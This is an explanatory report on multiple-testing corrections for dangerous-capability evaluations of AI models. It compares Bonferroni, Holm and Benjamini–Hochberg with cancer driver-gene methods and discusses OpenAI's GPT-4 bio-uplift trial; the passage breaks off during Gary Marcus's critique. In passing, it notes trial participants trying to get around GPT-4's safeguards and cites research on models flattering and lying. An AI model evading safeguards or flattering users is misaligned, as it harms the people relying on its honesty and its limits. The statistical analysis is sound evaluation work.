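# Multiple-testing correction for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

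## What an evaluation suite reports and what a correction does

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or developing a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own, so one model may undergo dozens. When researchers run many tests, some will come out positive by chance. Multiple-testing corrections are statistical methods that reduce the number of these false positives by requiring stronger evidence. Geneticists routinely use them when searching thousands of genes for the few that drive cancer. Whether evaluators of AI models should do the same depends on what their tests report and how a correction would change the conclusions drawn from them.

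### Tasks, attempts and thresholds

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks, questions or trials that evaluators run on one model to judge whether it has a dangerous capability. The tests in a suite can differ widely. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for biological risk in April 2026, it used red teaming (experts probing the model by hand), two uplift trials and several automated evaluations. An uplift trial compares people with access to a model to people without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a trial in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with nonexperts who had only the internet.

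Models respond differently from one run to the next, so evaluators often run the same task several times. An attempt is one independent run of the model on one task. Thresholds are broader than individual tasks: they are levels of capability that a developer has said in advance would call for a response.

In this report, a "pass" is a sign of danger, because it means that the model succeeded at a dangerous task or crossed a danger threshold. The reassuring verdict is a "clearance", a finding that the model lacks the capability that a task or suite tests for. Anthropic issued a clearance in July 2026, when it stated that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and development. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines another, in which Anthropic combined human-run and automated tests and concluded that the model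 could not replace the specialized expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon.

Either verdict can be wrong. A false alarm occurs when a model is recorded as passing but lacks the capability, and a miss occurs when a model is cleared but has the capability.

Developers use these verdicts to help decide whether to release a model, what safeguards to add, and whether to test further. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model released in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Test results rarely settle such decisions automatically. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview safety report, the company's policy has since February 2026 put less weight on binary threshold verdicts and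 more on an overall assessment of risk. A correction would therefore change some of the evidence, but the developer would still have to judge the overall risk.

### The error in a single test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the tester tries to reject. For a pass on a capability evaluation, the null hypothesis is that the model lacks the capability. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Whether a model lacks a capability can depend on who is using it. CSIS points out that the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice and of a state program.

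A count of successes is not yet a p-value. To get from one to the other, an evaluator has to know how often a model without the capability would appear to succeed anyway, through a lucky guess or a grading mistake. Call the chance of that on one attempt the false-success rate, and suppose it is 5%. The model makes ten attempts and succeeds on three. For a model without the capability, the chance of three or more successes is

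1 − (0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ + 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸) ≈ 0.012.

That probability is the p-value. Evaluators conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so they would count this pass as statistically significant.

A p-value describes how well the data fit a hypothesis. The probability that the hypothesis is true also depends on how plausible it was before the test, so a p-value of 0.012 does not mean there is a 1.2% chance that the model is harmless. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against this reading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (2016), which sets out the position of the American Statistical Association.

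Power is the chance that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, which here means that the model really has the capability. A capable model that succeeds on 40% of its attempts will reach the necessary three successes out of ten about 83% of the time, so the test's power is about 83%. In the other 17% of cases the test fails to reject, and an evaluator who then clears the model has missed a real capability. Holm (1979) explains in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* that accepting a null hypothesis is not a discovery, because the tester has set a limit on false rejections but not on errors in the other direction.

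### Forty tests

If a harmless model is given forty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 87%, and the average number is two.

A family is the set of tests that a researcher corrects together. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false rejection in that family.

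The 87% assumes that the tests are independent and that each has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, conditions that a real suite may not meet. Shalizi (2024), in *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, notes that without independence the chance of at least one false positive can lie anywhere between the rate for a single test and that rate multiplied by the number of tests. If all forty tests always gave the same result, the family-wise error rate would still be 5%. The rate for each test can also be below 5%. In the ten-attempt task above, two successes are too few to reject and three are more than enough, so the actual chance of a false alarm is 1.2%. Forty independent tasks of that kind would give at least one false alarm 37% of the time, which is much lower than 87% but still higher than most people would accept for a single test.

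The same problem occurs when researchers compare search systems. In *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) simulated groups of systems that were equal by construction, compared every pair, and counted how often a test reported at least one difference. Without a correction, the error rate was far above the nominal 5%.

A researcher may reasonably tolerate a single false positive in a long list. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of errors in the list instead. Let R be the number of null hypotheses rejected and V the number rejected in error. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, with the ratio counted as zero when R is zero.

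The definition of the false discovery rate depends on the convention that V/R is zero when there are no passes. If a model has none of the capabilities in the suite, every pass is a false alarm, so V/R equals 1 whenever there is any pass. No procedure can lower that share, but a procedure can limit how often any pass occurs, which in this case is the family-wise error rate. The two error rates are therefore equal for such a model. They differ only when some of the passes are real, and then the false discovery rate is smaller.

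The false discovery rate is also easy to confuse with the 5% attached to each test. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, explain that a 5% false positive rate means that 5% of the true null hypotheses are rejected, while a 5% false discovery rate means that 5% of the rejected null hypotheses are true. The two rates can differ widely. If an evaluator runs forty tests at the 0.05 level with 80% power, and the model has ten of the forty capabilities, the evaluator can expect 8 real passes and 1.5 false ones, so roughly one pass in six is false. With the same level and power, if the model has only two of the capabilities, the expected numbers are 1.6 real and 1.9 false, so more than half the passes are false.

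### Four corrections and ten p-values

Suppose a suite of ten tests gives these p-values: 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.041, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. Without a correction, an evaluator using a significance level of 0.05 rejects the first six null hypotheses.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and rejects only the null hypotheses whose p-values are at or below the result. With ten tests the cutoff is 0.005, and two rejections remain. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% under any dependence between the tests, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. If the tests are independent, an exact calculation gives a cutoff of 0.0051, so Bonferroni is only slightly stricter than necessary. The correction also reduces power. The ten-attempt task now needs four successes instead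 of three, which lowers the chance of detecting the capable model from 83% to 62%.

Holm's procedure compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/10, 0.05/9, 0.05/8 and so on. It rejects each null hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its threshold, then stops. In the example, it rejects the hypotheses with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004 and stops at 0.012, which is above 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

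The relaxed cutoffs are safe because, until the procedure makes its first mistake, every hypothesis it has rejected was false, so all the true null hypotheses remain. The divisor at that point is therefore at least as large as the number of true nulls, which is enough for the Bonferroni argument to hold. Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni and is also valid under any dependence between the tests. It can do noticeably better when several effects are very strong. In Holm's ten-test example with four very strong effects and two moderate ones, the chance of detecting both moderate effects rises from 0.439 to 0.565.

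In the **Benjamini–Hochberg** procedure, the evaluator chooses a tolerable false discovery rate, q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the one at rank i with a cutoff of i × q/m. The evaluator then finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its cutoff, and rejects that null hypothesis and every one ranked before it. With ten p-values and q at 0.05, the cutoffs rise in steps of 0.005. In the example, the p-values at ranks 6 and 5 are above their cutoffs (0.041 against 0.030, and 0.030 against 0.025). The largest rank that meets its cutoff is 4, where 0.018 is below 0.020, so the evaluator rejects four null hypotheses.

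The cutoffs come from comparing the expected number of false positives with the number of rejections. If all ten null hypotheses were true, a cutoff of 0.018 would produce 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false positives on average. The evaluator has four rejections at that cutoff, so the ratio is 0.18/4, or 4.5%. Raising the cutoff to 0.030 gives five rejections and a ratio of 0.30/5, or 6%, which is above the limit q. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure is equivalent to choosing the cutoff that gives the most rejections while keeping this ratio within q.

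Because the search starts with the largest p-value, a result can be significant even if its p-value exceeds its own cutoff. If the fourth and fifth p-values had been 0.022 and 0.024, the fifth would have been below its cutoff of 0.025, and both results would have counted as significant. This can't happen with Holm's method, which starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that exceeds its cutoff.

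The extra rejections can matter. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed a trial of two heart attack treatments that made fifteen comparisons in one family. Three comparisons, concerning allergic reactions and bleeding, were significant under the Bonferroni correction. Under their own procedure, the reduction in deaths was also significant, with a p-value of 0.0095.

The original proof required independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to tests with a form of positive dependence. This condition requires, roughly, that a high score on a test whose null hypothesis is true never makes high scores on the other tests less likely. They also showed that the result holds for discrete test statistics, such as counts of successes.

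**Benjamini–Yekutieli.** For all other kinds of dependence, the same paper gives a stricter version, which divides q by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m and then proceeds as before. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, so q shrinks from 0.05 to 0.017 and only the smallest p-value remains significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff |
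| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
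| 9 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| **Rejections** | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In the last column, Benjamini–Yekutieli rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, which is a little odd because the false discovery rate is usually the more lenient standard. Benjamini–Yekutieli controls that rate under any dependence between the tests, which requires stricter thresholds, and these are looser than Bonferroni's only from the third-smallest p-value onward. Any method that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the false discovery rate, so an evaluator who has this list and doesn't know how the tests depend on each other would do better with Holm.

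How tests in an AI suite depend on each other is partly guesswork. Tasks often share a grader and a set of tools, so a fault that creates a false success on one task will tend to create more on others. This positive dependence favors the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Tests can also be negatively dependent, for instance if tasks share a fixed computing budget and a long run on one leaves less for the next.

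### The q-value

A list of the tests that survive correction at one chosen level doesn't show how close the others came. The q-value of a test is the smallest false discovery rate at which that test would still count as a rejection. Its simplest form comes directly from the Benjamini–Hochberg calculation. In the example, the fourth test has a q-value of 0.045, the fifth 0.060 and the sixth 0.068. An evaluator who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% would keep all six of the original passes.

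A result's q-value applies to the whole list down to that result, so it does not give the chance that this particular pass is false. The weakest pass on a list is usually more likely to be false than the average pass. *MultipleTesting.com* (2021) describes a separate measure for judging a single result, the local false discovery rate, as hard to estimate precisely.

Storey and Tibshirani use a less conservative version of the q-value. Benjamini–Hochberg in effect assumes that every null hypothesis might be true, while their method estimates the proportion that are true from the large p-values, which real effects seldom produce. With a cutoff of 0.5, the estimate is twice the share of p-values above 0.5. Two of the ten are above it, so an estimated 40% of the null hypotheses are true. Every q-value falls to 40% of its Benjamini–Hochberg value, and all six passes remain significant at 0.05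 after correction.

This estimate is sensible with thousands of genes, but with ten tests it depends entirely on two p-values. Brinster, Köttgen and colleagues (2018), in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate*, simulated families of various sizes and found that, when every null hypothesis was true, q-value methods made the most false rejections in families of 32 tests or fewer. Evaluation suites of a few dozen tasks are in or near this range. In a real follow-up study of 57 genetic variants, Storey's version declared all 57 significant, including one whose effect pointed the opposite way from the original finding. Brinster and colleagues recommend controlling the family-wise error rate for small families.

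### What a correction needs

All of these procedures take p-values as given and cannot correct inaccurate ones. In the ten-attempt example, three successes gave a p-value of 0.012, assuming a 5% false-success rate. If the true rate is 10%, the correct p-value is 0.070, and the pass should not have counted as significant even without correction. Treating related questions as independent also makes p-values too small. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that on popular benchmarks the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in a score, can be more than three times as large once the calculation accounts for groups of related questions.

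A correction also needs the complete list of tests. If a developer published only the six smallest p-values in the example, all six would be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05, but only four are significant when the procedure is applied to the full list. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

Someone also has to decide which tests to correct together as a family. Biology and cybersecurity tests could form one family or two. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the false discovery rate separately in several families also controls it overall, provided that the families are large and do not consist only of true null hypotheses. A small suite run on a harmless model meets neither condition.

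The evaluator has to choose which error rate to limit. The family-wise error rate suits cases where one false pass would make the overall conclusion wrong, such as when a single pass is enough to block a release. The false discovery rate suits screening, where each pass goes on to a second round of testing and the main worry is wasting that round on false passes. Neither rate limits misses, and at a fixed number of attempts every one of these corrections makes misses more likely.

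## The case for correcting: passes treated like candidate cancer genes

Accepting more misses makes sense because an uncorrected suite raises many false alarms. A harmless model has a 37% chance of raising at least one false alarm across forty of the ten-attempt tasks described above. An institute that tests twenty such models in a year should expect false alarms on about seven of them. A Bonferroni correction would require four successes on a task instead of three. This would lower the chance to 4% per model, and the institute could expect fewer than one false alarm in the year.

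After a false alarm, the developer may delay a release while staff repeat the test, or add safeguards that get in the way of biologists and security researchers doing ordinary work. False alarms also erode trust in the tests. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, describes how this happens at companies that test product changes on their users, as Spotify does. People who notice that many positive results are false start to discount all of them and spend time checking results in other ways. A release committee that has watched five passes disappear on retesting would likewise have some reason to doubt the sixth, even though it might be real.

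Cancer genetics had this problem on a much larger scale, and its solution is the model for people who want to correct passes.

### How geneticists find driver genes

Tumors accumulate mutations, most of which have no effect on the cancer's growth. A driver gene is one whose mutations help the tumor grow. Sequencing doesn't directly show which genes are drivers, so geneticists look for genes that have more mutations across many patients than chance would produce.

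They start by estimating the background mutation rate, which is how often mutations appear in a gene when they make no difference to the tumor. If the rate is four per million letters of DNA in each tumor, a gene with 1,500 letters of coding sequence should have 1,500 × 200 × 4/1,000,000 = 1.2 mutations across 200 tumors.

Next, they compute a p-value for each of about 19,000 genes, which is the chance of seeing at least the observed number of mutations if mutations occur only at the background rate. For a gene with 1.2 expected mutations, the chance of nine or more is about 0.000005, using the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events.

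The geneticists then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, often with a tolerable false discovery rate of 0.1. The cutoff for the top-ranked gene is 0.1/19,000, or 0.0000053, so a gene with nine mutations qualifies on its own. A gene with eight mutations has a p-value of 0.000037, which is small enough if at least seven other genes have p-values as small, because the cutoff at rank eight is 0.000042. The geneticists keep every gene with a q-value below 0.1 and follow up on the list in the laboratory, expecting up to a tenth of it to be false on average.

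Without a correction, chance could account for most of the list of candidate genes. *Comparison of different functional prediction scores using a gene-based permutation model* (2019) tried seven scoring methods on breast cancer data and counted a gene as a candidate driver if its p-value was 0.01 or less. By chance alone, each method would flag about 198 of the 19,835 genes. The methods flagged between 158 and 263 genes each, and 942 different genes in total.

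### 450 genes, then 11

The procedure works only if the p-values are right. In *Mutational heterogeneity in cancer and the search for new cancer genes*, Lawrence, Stojanov and colleagues (2013) applied the standard methods of the time to 178 lung tumors and got 450 genes with q-values below 0.1. Of these, 101 were genes for olfactory receptors, the proteins that detect smells. The list also included the gene for titin, a muscle protein and the longest protein in the human body. The tests already allowed for gene length, so titin's length doesn't explain its presence. Other research groups had already published some of these implausible genes as findings.

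The standard methods went wrong by using an average background rate for the whole genome, when the real rate varies more than fivefold from region to region. It is higher in DNA that cells copy late and in genes that cells seldom use, and olfactory receptor genes have both features. In the example above, if the gene's true background rate were eight per million instead of four, nine mutations would have a p-value of 0.0009 instead of 0.000005, which is far above the cutoff.

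More data made this worse. In 200 tumors, a gene with double the assumed mutation rate has about 2.4 mutations instead of the expected 1.2, a difference too small to stand out. In 5,000 tumors, it has about 60 instead of the expected 30, which has a p-value of about one in a million. Lawrence and colleagues point out that a larger sample makes even modest errors in the model statistically significant. The same would happen to an evaluator who assumed too low a false-success rate and increased the number of attempts.

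Lawrence and colleagues responded with MutSigCV, a method that estimates a separate background rate for each gene. It uses silent mutations inside the gene and mutations in the surrounding noncoding DNA, which are unlikely to matter to the tumor. These are usually too few for a good estimate, so MutSigCV pools data from genes that have similar activity and that cells copy at a similar time. It also adjusts for the number and types of mutations in each patient. When they ran it on the same lung tumors, the list shrank from 450 genes to 11, ten of which already had links to lung or other cancers. The false discovery rate cutoff stayed at 0.1, so the improvement came from better p-values.

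Some methods still produced false positives after MutSigCV. *Differential analysis between somatic mutation and germline variation profiles reveals cancer-related genes* (2017) tested a method that checks whether a gene also varies a lot in the general population. It flagged almost no olfactory receptors, while five other methods often flagged more. *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* (2017), which introduced the dNdScv method, reports a different source of error. A few genes were significant only because the same sequencing or mapping mistake had occurred in many samples, so the researchers removed the false mutations and reran the analysis. A faulty grader in an AI evaluation suite could cause a similar false positive by scoring the same wrong answer as a success on every attempt.

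### Testing the method on shuffled tumors

Bergstrom, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *Generating realistic null hypothesis of cancer mutational landscapes using SigProfilerSimulator*, checked how often these tools flag a gene when there is nothing to find. They took the mutations from 1,024 breast cancers, leaving out 23 tumors with unusually many, and moved them to random positions. The shuffling preserved the mix of mutation types and the number of mutations on each chromosome. Randomly placed mutations can't favor driver genes, so every gene a tool flags is a false positive. They repeated this 100 times at each of two levels of detail and ran three tools on the shuffled data.

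When there are no true driver genes, controlling the false discovery rate at 0.1 should mean that at most one shuffled dataset in ten has any genes that pass. Bergstrom and colleagues give the expected number of false drivers as less than 0.1 per dataset.

| Tool | False drivers per dataset, q below 0.1 | Any false drivers left at a cutoff of 0.01? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MutSigCV (version 1.41) | 1.3 to 1.6 | Yes |
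| MutSig2CV | 0.2 to 0.3 | No |
| dNdScv | 0.02 to 0.03 | No |

All three tools used the same q-value cutoff, yet the worst produced at least 40 times as many false drivers as the best. The accuracy of the correction depended on the null model. MutSigCV, which had removed 439 genes from the lung cancer list, still produced more than ten times the expected number of false drivers.

The test may be a little unfair to MutSigCV. Shuffling spreads mutations within each chromosome without regard to when cells copy each region of DNA, so the shuffled tumors lack some of the regional differences that MutSigCV tries to correct for. Its error rate on real tumors could be lower. Still, nobody would have detected the problem from its q-values alone. An evaluator who corrects passes would also need a reliable false-success rate for each task.

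### Six genes or twenty

Testing fewer genes makes each one easier to detect. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *Whole Exome Sequencing Identifies Frequent Somatic Mutations in Cell-Cell Adhesion Genes*, studied 198 lung tumors from Chinese patients. They ran MutSigCV on 18,862 genes, and only six had q-values below 0.1. They thought this was probably due to the relatively small number of mutations and the very large number of tests. So they restricted the analysis to cancer-related genes, reapplied Benjamini–Hochberg, and found 20 such genes.

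One of the new genes was CDH10, which was mutated in 14.6% of the tumors. When Li and colleagues silenced it in lung cancer cells, the cells multiplied and invaded faster, and when they increased its activity in mouse cells, growth slowed. This fits a gene that normally suppresses tumors.

Some of the genes added in the second analysis may be there because Li and colleagues also switched to a cruder background model, rather than because the smaller family revealed real drivers that the correction had hidden. They applied one rate for each type of mutation to every gene, which is close to the assumption that had put olfactory receptors on the earlier list. CDH10 is less active in the lung than in the brain or prostate, and low activity tends to go with a high background rate. The researchers also narrowed the family after the first analysis had returned only six genes, and they did not adjust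 the new q-values for that second try.

*Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* handles this better. The researchers corrected across 20,090 genes in 30 datasets and found 180 drivers. They then tested a restricted set of genes and reported 24 additional drivers separately. An AI evaluator could do the same by naming a few tasks of special concern before testing, then reporting separate results for the full set of tasks and for those few.

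### Corrections in AI research

AI researchers already use these methods when they compare models or study how models behave. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg because it keeps more statistical power in exploratory work. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the procedure to 18 experiments on the internal mechanisms behind flattery and lying, and 14 remain significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier findings that uncorrected pairwise tests between models can make rankings unstable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies, including Benjamini–Hochberg and no correction.

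*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), a study of whether language models have coherent values, is the nearest parallel to the genetic method. Ajayi and colleagues wrote 100 "ladders", each a statement in seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. For each ladder, they measured how well a version's position predicted whether a model would choose it over other statements. They then shuffled the positions 200 times to estimate how well position would appear to predict choices by chance, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the 100 ladders for each model. Across 16 models, about 95% of the ladders remained significant after correction.

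*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) better illustrates how much the choice of correction can matter. It tests whether chatbots act on needs that users imply but don't state. One of its three measures, called Recovery, scores whether a model offers a useful next step after the user has signaled that the task is finished. To see whether their measures track six standard benchmarks, Harfi and colleagues computed all 36 correlations among the nine measures, using 16 models. Without correction, 33 were significant. All 33 survived Benjamini–Hochberg, and 26 survived Holm. Of the six correlations between Recovery and the standard benchmarks, three were significant before correction. All three survived Benjamini–Hochberg, but none survived Holm.

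Benjamini–Hochberg removed nothing because so many results were significant. The cutoff at rank 33 is 33 × 0.05/36 = 0.046, which is hardly stricter than 0.05. Holm's procedure stopped after rejecting 26 null hypotheses, when the next p-value had to be at or below 0.05/10 = 0.005. With 16 models, a p-value that low requires a correlation of about 0.65.

Harfi and colleagues treat the Holm result as statistical support for their claim that Recovery measures something the standard benchmarks miss. The support is weak because the average correlation is 0.51, and 16 models are too few for a correlation of that size to survive the correction. Their direct comparison of averages is stronger evidence. The standard benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.83, and the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero. Safety evaluators would make the same mistake if they treated a pass that fails a correction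 as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

These papers are precedents for correcting a list of research findings, but none of them tests for a dangerous capability. Losing a finding to correction matters less than missing a dangerous capability.

### Paying for the correction with more attempts

Supporters of correction can reply that the lost power is recoverable. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. A Bonferroni correction would require about 2.1 times as many questions. The much less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction overturned no significant difference larger than five percentage points.

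Power lost to correction is easier to recover in the forty-task suite than in a genetics study. Requiring four successes in ten attempts instead of three lowered the test's power from 83% to 62%. If the evaluator makes 16 attempts and requires five successes, the power returns to 83%, and the test still meets the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00125. Geneticists would have to find more patients to get the same benefit, while the evaluator of an automated task only has to run it six more times. An uplift trial is much harder to enlarge because it needs human participants.

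### Which error rate to control

Schultzberg bases the choice of which error rate to control on how bad each kind of error is, so strict thresholds make sense if a false positive is much worse than a false negative. Schultzberg recommends family-wise control for product tests because a false positive leads a specific team to release a feature that does nothing. A pass on a dangerous-capability evaluation seems similar when it can hold back a model.

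Schultzberg also argues that the false discovery rate is a poor fit when real effects are rare, citing an estimate that about 70% of the effects in one large set of product tests were null. This argument is less convincing, because geneticists use the false discovery rate to find driver genes, which are far rarer than the real effects in those tests, at about 180 in 20,090. Geneticists can tolerate some errors because the genes on their list go on to further testing.

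Benjamini–Hochberg also has little advantage over Bonferroni when real effects are rare. Schultzberg simulated experiments with eight independent measures and compared how often each method detected at least one real effect. Benjamini–Hochberg did so 4.7 percentage points more often when all eight effects were real, but only 0.8 points more often when just one was. Yet a single real effect is enough to relax its cutoff for the remaining tests. In simulations with one strong effect and a nominal rate of 5%, Benjamini–Hochberg made at least one false rejection about 9% of the time.

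In an AI suite, this relaxation can make a pass on one task depend on results from unrelated tasks. With forty tasks and a false discovery rate of 5%, four successes out of ten are enough for a pass whatever the other results. Three successes have a p-value of 0.0115, which counts only if at least ten tasks have three or more successes, because the cutoff first exceeds that value at rank ten, where it is 0.0125. So whether three successes on a virology task count as a pass could depend on how well the model writes phishing emails. A developer could also loosen the cutoff for difficult tasks by adding easy ones that every modern model passes. This dependence on other tasks matters more for a verdict on one specific danger than for a list of leads.

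Holm's procedure avoids most of this and may not lose many detections. Schultzberg applied several corrections to 1,296 real Spotify experiments, which contained 1,840 comparisons. Without a correction, 32.3% of the comparisons met the criteria for release. The figure was 28.0% with Benjamini–Hochberg, 27.7% with Holm and 23.1% with Bonferroni. Nobody knows which of these changes really worked, so the figures show how strict each method was in practice, not which was most accurate. Holm's figure was very close to Benjamini–Hochberg's, even though Holm controls the stricter error rate. Together with the advice from Brinster and colleagues on small families, this makes Holm the better default for a suite of a few dozen tasks in which any pass can block a release.

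The family has to match the decision as well. In Schultzberg's framework, a product change can be released only if it improves at least one success measure and harms no "guardrail" measure. Only the success measures need correcting when deciding whether to release, because a false positive on a guardrail can't cause a release by itself. When deciding whether to abort an experiment, every measure belongs in the family. A dangerous-capability suite resembles the decision to abort if a pass on any task can stop the model's release.

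An evaluator who tests many models must also choose whether to correct each model's suite separately or all of them together. If an institute corrects each suite separately at the 5% level, it can still expect up to one false alarm for every twenty harmless models. *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* first corrected each of its 30 datasets separately, then corrected all of the roughly 600,000 p-values together, because merging the separate lists can raise the overall false discovery rate.

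If every pass leads only to a retest, a looser rule may be enough. *Systematic identification of novel cancer genes* (2021) sets its cutoff at one divided by the number of genes, up to a maximum of 0.05, so that chance should produce one false positive per analysis. For forty tasks the cutoff would be 0.025, and the evaluator would accept in advance having to investigate about one false alarm per harmless model.

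### From genes to tasks

The comparison with genetics is strongest when evaluators use a suite for screening, where they run many tests in parallel and must decide which passes to investigate first. Ranking the passes by q-value helps them decide. They could also borrow the shuffled-tumor test by running the whole suite on a model known to lack the capabilities and counting the passes.

The number of tests is a more serious difference. Most genes are not drivers, so nearly all of the 19,000 p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Tumour mutations in long noncoding RNAs enhance cell fitness* (2023) uses this to check driver-finding methods by plotting their p-values against those an accurate null model would produce. Forty p-values are too few to make this check sensitive. MutSigCV also needs many similar genes to pool, whereas a suite may contain only one or two similar tasks.

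Follow-up differs too. Li and colleagues could study CDH10 with standard cell lines and assays, and no decision depended on getting the answer first. Evaluators can rerun an automated hacking task overnight, but repeating an uplift trial means recruiting new participants and delaying the release. A later study can still find a driver gene that an earlier one missed, whereas a developer may release a model whose dangerous capability went undetected.

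Finally, geneticists expect about one gene in a hundred to drive cancer, while a leading AI model may have most of the capabilities a suite tests. If thirty of forty tasks produce passes, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff at rank thirty is 0.0375, and the procedure will remove very few of them, as happened with the 33 correlations in ProactBench. The correction would mostly affect weaker models with a few scattered passes, and would rarely change the result for the most capable ones.

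## The case against correcting: a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

A correction matters most when a model shows a few weak signs of danger, as GPT-4 seemed to when OpenAI tested it for biological risk. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift trial with 100 people. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences were statistically significant. According to a footnote, one of them would have been significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. The dispute over that footnote covers most of the argument about whether to correct safety evaluations.

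### The GPT-4 trial

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 could use only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. The students with GPT-4 had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

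Every participant did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in random order and within five hours. Specialists who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participant found it, for a total of five measures.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. The other three measures showed no clear benefit. For each measure, task and group, OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which tests for a difference between two averages in one direction only. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was statistically significant. A second test based on ranks gave the same result.

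OpenAI writes in the footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so made no adjustment, "this difference would be statistically significant", but doesn't specify which difference. With 25 people per arm, the students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if their average scores had a standard deviation below about 0.5, which is unlikely on a ten-point scale. For the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the limit is about 1.9. The footnote therefore probably refers to the experts, or to both groups combined.

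OpenAI interpreted the result fairly carefully. It wrote that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats, and it listed low statistical power among the study's limitations. Some press coverage was less careful. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result good news, "sort of".

GPT-4 was already public, so the trial could not prevent its release. OpenAI wanted to develop a "tripwire", a test that would warn of danger in later models. Such a test is of little use if it usually misses real danger. The correction could cause this test to miss a danger, and so could the trial's design. Participants used a version of GPT-4 that couldn't browse the web or run code, worked alone, and could ignore the model altogether.

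### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied that OpenAI had analyzed its data wrongly and underreported the risk. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons and report the one that looks significant. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that a single test of accuracy could answer it without correction. He called the error the opposite of p-hacking (trying many analyses until a weak result looks significant) and assumed it was an honest mistake.

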